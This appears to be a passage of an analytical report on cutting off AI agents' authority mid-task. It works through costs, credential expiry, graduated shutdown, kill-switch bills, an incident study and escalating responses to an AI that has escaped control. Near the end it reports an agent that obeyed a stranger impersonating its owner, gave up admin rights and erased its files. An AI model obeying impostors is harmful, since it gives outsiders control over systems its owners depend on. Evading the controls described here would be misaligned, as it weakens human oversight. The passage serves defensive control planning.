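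Suppose the alarm goes off after the transfer agent has made the debit. The company stops giving the agent work, and the bank refuses any further requests from it. A clerk with a separate credential reads the original payment order and asks B's bank whether the credit has arrived. If it hasn't, the clerk makes the credit, then checks both balances and completes the log. The clerk shouldn't rely on the agent's own notes, because a compromised agent could have changed the payee.

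Suppose that the clerk's time costs 50 euros and that 2 per cent of handovers fail, losing the 10,000 euros. The procedure then costs 50 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 250 euros on average, whether or not the agent is compromised. With p as the probability of compromise, the possible responses compare as follows:

| Response after the debit | Average cost (euros) | p = 1% | p = 8% | p = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
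| Leave all authority in place | 50,000p | 500 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| Leave only the right to make the credit | 10,000p | 100 | 800 | 5,000 |
| Cut everything and strand the money | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut everything and have a clerk finish | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

If a clerk is ready, cutting the agent's permissions is better than leaving it alone when 50,000p > 250, or p > 0.005. Having the clerk ready lowers the level of suspicion that justifies a cut from one in five to one in 200.

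The table also shows that below 2.5 per cent, the cheapest response is to let the agent finish its own work, leaving it only the right to make the credit. Above 2.5 per cent, the clerk should make the credit.

Having a clerk finish interrupted transfers saves a lot of money even when most alarms are false. Suppose the earlier alarm, which catches 90 per cent of compromised runs and also goes off in 1 per cent of sound ones, always goes off just after the debit. In 1,000 transfers with one compromised agent, it goes off about 11 times. Stranding the money each time costs about 109,000 euros in total and prevents an average of 45,000 euros in theft. With a clerk to finish the transfers, the same cuts cost about 2,700 euros.

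These figures assume that the fence works immediately. If a compromised agent can take 20,000 euros before the fence works, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 per cent, which is still low.

A bigger worry is that many agents may need the clerk at once. If a company loses access to a whole model, 200 transfers could stop between debit and credit within a minute. A clerk who handles 20 an hour would need ten hours to finish them, and some bills will fall due before then. If 30 per cent of handovers fail, the average handover costs 3,050 euros and the threshold rises to 6.1 per cent. The clerk's credential is also worth stealing, so it should only permit credits that match a debit in the bank's records.

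### Credentials that expire in the middle of a task

A time-limited credential is a withdrawal scheduled in advance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, want agents to have non-transferable credentials with a limited scope and lifetime. Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem, and it limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy.

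A credential can expire while the agent is halfway through a transfer, after it has debited one account but before it has credited the other. If the credential lasts for a time T and the gap between debit and credit is w, the chance that it expires in the gap is w/T, assuming transfers start at random moments. With a three-second gap, a one-hour credential strands one transfer in 1,200, and a five-minute credential strands one in 100. At 1,000 transfers a day, shortening the credential's life from an hour to five minutes therefore raises the number of stranded transfers from about one a day to ten.

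The bank can prevent most of these failures by refusing a debit if the credential is about to expire. The company could also let the right to credit last longer than the right to debit. Tallam's design allows this because each permission has its own expiry time, but an agent has only the permissions that everyone in its chain of delegation still holds. If a finance manager's grant to a planning agent ends at 5 pm, the transfer agent below it loses the right to credit at 5 pm, whatever its own expiry time. The right to credit therefore has to be extended in every grant along the chain.

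Tallam's design also fails closed, meaning an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. This is a sensible default before the debit, but afterward a brief outage in one of those controls strands the money just as a revocation would.

Automatic renewal avoids such interruptions, but it also lets a compromised agent keep its access. Bengio and colleagues say organisations need a clear policy for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them. The credentials could expire, transfer or require a new authorisation. A reasonable policy for the transfer agent would let it finish transfers it has started but require a new authorisation for others.

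Perez describes a proposal to build the same idea into computer hardware. Processors would stop unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation, so a dangerous system would stop even if nobody could agree to shut it down. But a renewal missed by mistake would stop every agent that depended on those processors, whatever it was doing.

### Graduated responses and who repairs the damage

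Bengio and colleagues recommend graduated intervention, which ranges from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and terminating it. Organisations that deploy agents should set the thresholds in proportion to the severity of the problem. Graduated intervention makes sense when suspicion builds slowly, but even a pause can do harm if it falls between a debit and its matching credit.

They also say that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. This matters because switching the agent off would neither complete nor reverse the 10,000-euro transfer. They add that the responsible party may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. In the transfer, one company runs the agent and two banks hold the accounts, so each might wait for another to act. A contract that names who completes or reverses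 a stranded payment would prevent that.

The companion report leaves the retirement of agents to future work, including how to revoke credentials, end background tasks and sub-agents, and preserve evidence. An orderly withdrawal needs all of these steps. The report's guidance is therefore more developed for an agent that malfunctions than for one that works properly but that a company no longer wants.

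Colgan and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control: detection, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing network providers to disconnect it, and finally cutting the electricity. They put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most disruptive. It may also fail, since data centres have backup power, and they conclude that US officials couldn't lawfully order one quickly. A company that postpones a less disruptive early measure because a drastic one remains available may find that the drastic one doesn't work.

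Two American bills would have required someone to consider the harm a shutdown can do. One was *SB 1047*, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to fully shut down training, the model itself and any derivatives they controlled. Perez quotes a clause requiring developers to take into account that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown.

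The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 but not enacted, is more specific. The draft (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. It also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, and mentions the risk to critical infrastructure. Switching to a backup is close to handing work to a trusted party, and Notion did something similar when it lost Fable 5. But Perez notes that neither bill specifies the order in which to apply its measures. An operator could comply with the list and still shut the system down before the backup is ready.

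### Restoring authority

After cutting an agent's permissions, the company has to decide what would justify restoring them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) discusses this for future markets in which large numbers of agents trade tasks. Automatic circuit breakers would raise transaction costs, limit the rate of requests or, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity. The system would return to full operation only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

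Tomašev and colleagues also call for procedures to resume a task safely if the interruption turns out to have been unwarranted. Overseers would have to track every sub-process that an agent had started or delegated to stop the whole task reliably, and they could use the same record to restart it. If the transfer agent resumes from its own memory, which may not include the credit the clerk has already made, it could pay B twice. The company therefore has to update the agent's record before it restores any permission to pay.

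A company can restore an agent's authority in stages. Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 euros a day and a compromised agent would steal everything within its reach on the first day. If p is the probability that the agent is compromised and L is the amount it can reach, restoring access is worthwhile only if pL < 100. That requires p to be below 0.2 per cent if the agent can reach 50,000 euros, but only below 1 per cent if it can reach 10,000. The company can restore a narrow permission while it is still investigating, which also helps if the original credential was too broad.

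Perez proposes that government stop orders give reasons, state the conditions for resuming and say who may certify that a company has met them. The orders would also expire after a short period unless the government showed again that they were necessary. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended similarly, with a fix, a government check and staged restoration, but no statute required these steps.

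An expiry date on a suspension is a good protection against a government that stops a company's product and then neglects the case. It is a poor default when a company suspends its own agent, because the agent would get its access back if the investigation ran late, even if it was still under suspicion. The company should set a deadline for someone to decide whether to restore access, and keep access closed until that decision is made.

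### How rarely anyone stops a harmful system

All of this assumes that somebody orders a cut. Perez's incident study suggests that people usually don't, since about 80 per cent of its cases had no stop. The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had set beforehand. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

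Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

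The pattern is different for systems that act over several steps with little supervision, which Perez calls agentic. People or institutions stopped 38 of the 120 incidents with such systems, or 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic tools. In 35 of the remaining 82 incidents, something needed to stop the system was missing, and in 30 of those it was the technical means. That leaves 47 incidents, more than half of the 82, in which somebody could have stopped the system but didn't.

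These numbers come from a database of cases in which something went wrong, so they will often leave out timely stops that prevented any harm. Perez also didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classified the incident as no stop. Many harms are over in an instant, so "no stop" doesn't always mean that somebody failed to act.

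The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. The degree of autonomy was among the least reliable judgements, which weakens the figures for agents. The main result doesn't depend on the contested cases, because resolving them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 per cent.

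Perez's three main questions didn't cover whether a stop itself did harm, which is the most important limit for choosing between cutting and waiting. A stranded payment or a frozen coding task may look like an ordinary outage and never reach a database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents involve deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms, where stopping the system would rarely endanger anyone. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, so they are a better guide to cars and robots than to agents that handle money.

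Even so, this is the strongest evidence that stopping too little may be a more common failure than stopping harmfully. No comparable collection of harmful stops exists, and few are well documented. Lac-Mégantic shows that a single bad stop can be catastrophic, so severity matters as well as frequency. But a general rule to hesitate before cutting an agent's access would probably make the more common failure worse.

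It makes more sense to prepare so that a cut does less damage. Perez's data don't show why people left available stops unused, but fear of disrupting other work is a plausible reason in some cases. If so, a company that has a clerk ready to finish stranded transfers will reduce both the damage from each cut and its staff's hesitation to make one.

The law does little to encourage such preparation. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, only three have binding provisions for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The EU Act specifies whom each party must notify but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The survey leaves out industry-specific laws, such as vehicle codes, so it understates the rules that apply to a robotaxi.

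Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls part of an agent's operation to maintain a way to stop that part and to follow a joint interruption plan made before deployment. Regulators would also get emergency powers over cloud providers and other infrastructure. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service running while an AI system is down.

Attackers can also exploit agents that are easier to stop, so Perez wants systems to verify who gives a stop command. Perez cites an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match its owner's. On the stranger's orders, it handed over its administrator rights, erased its files and switched itself off.

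Perez also proposes that the law require a delay between some instructions and their irreversible effects, like the delay Railway now applies to deletions. If both banks held transfers for ten minutes before settling them, the company could cut off the agent immediately after the debit and still cancel the transfer, leaving no money stranded. Urgent payments would also arrive ten minutes late, so Perez would limit such delays to actions that can do serious harm and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.
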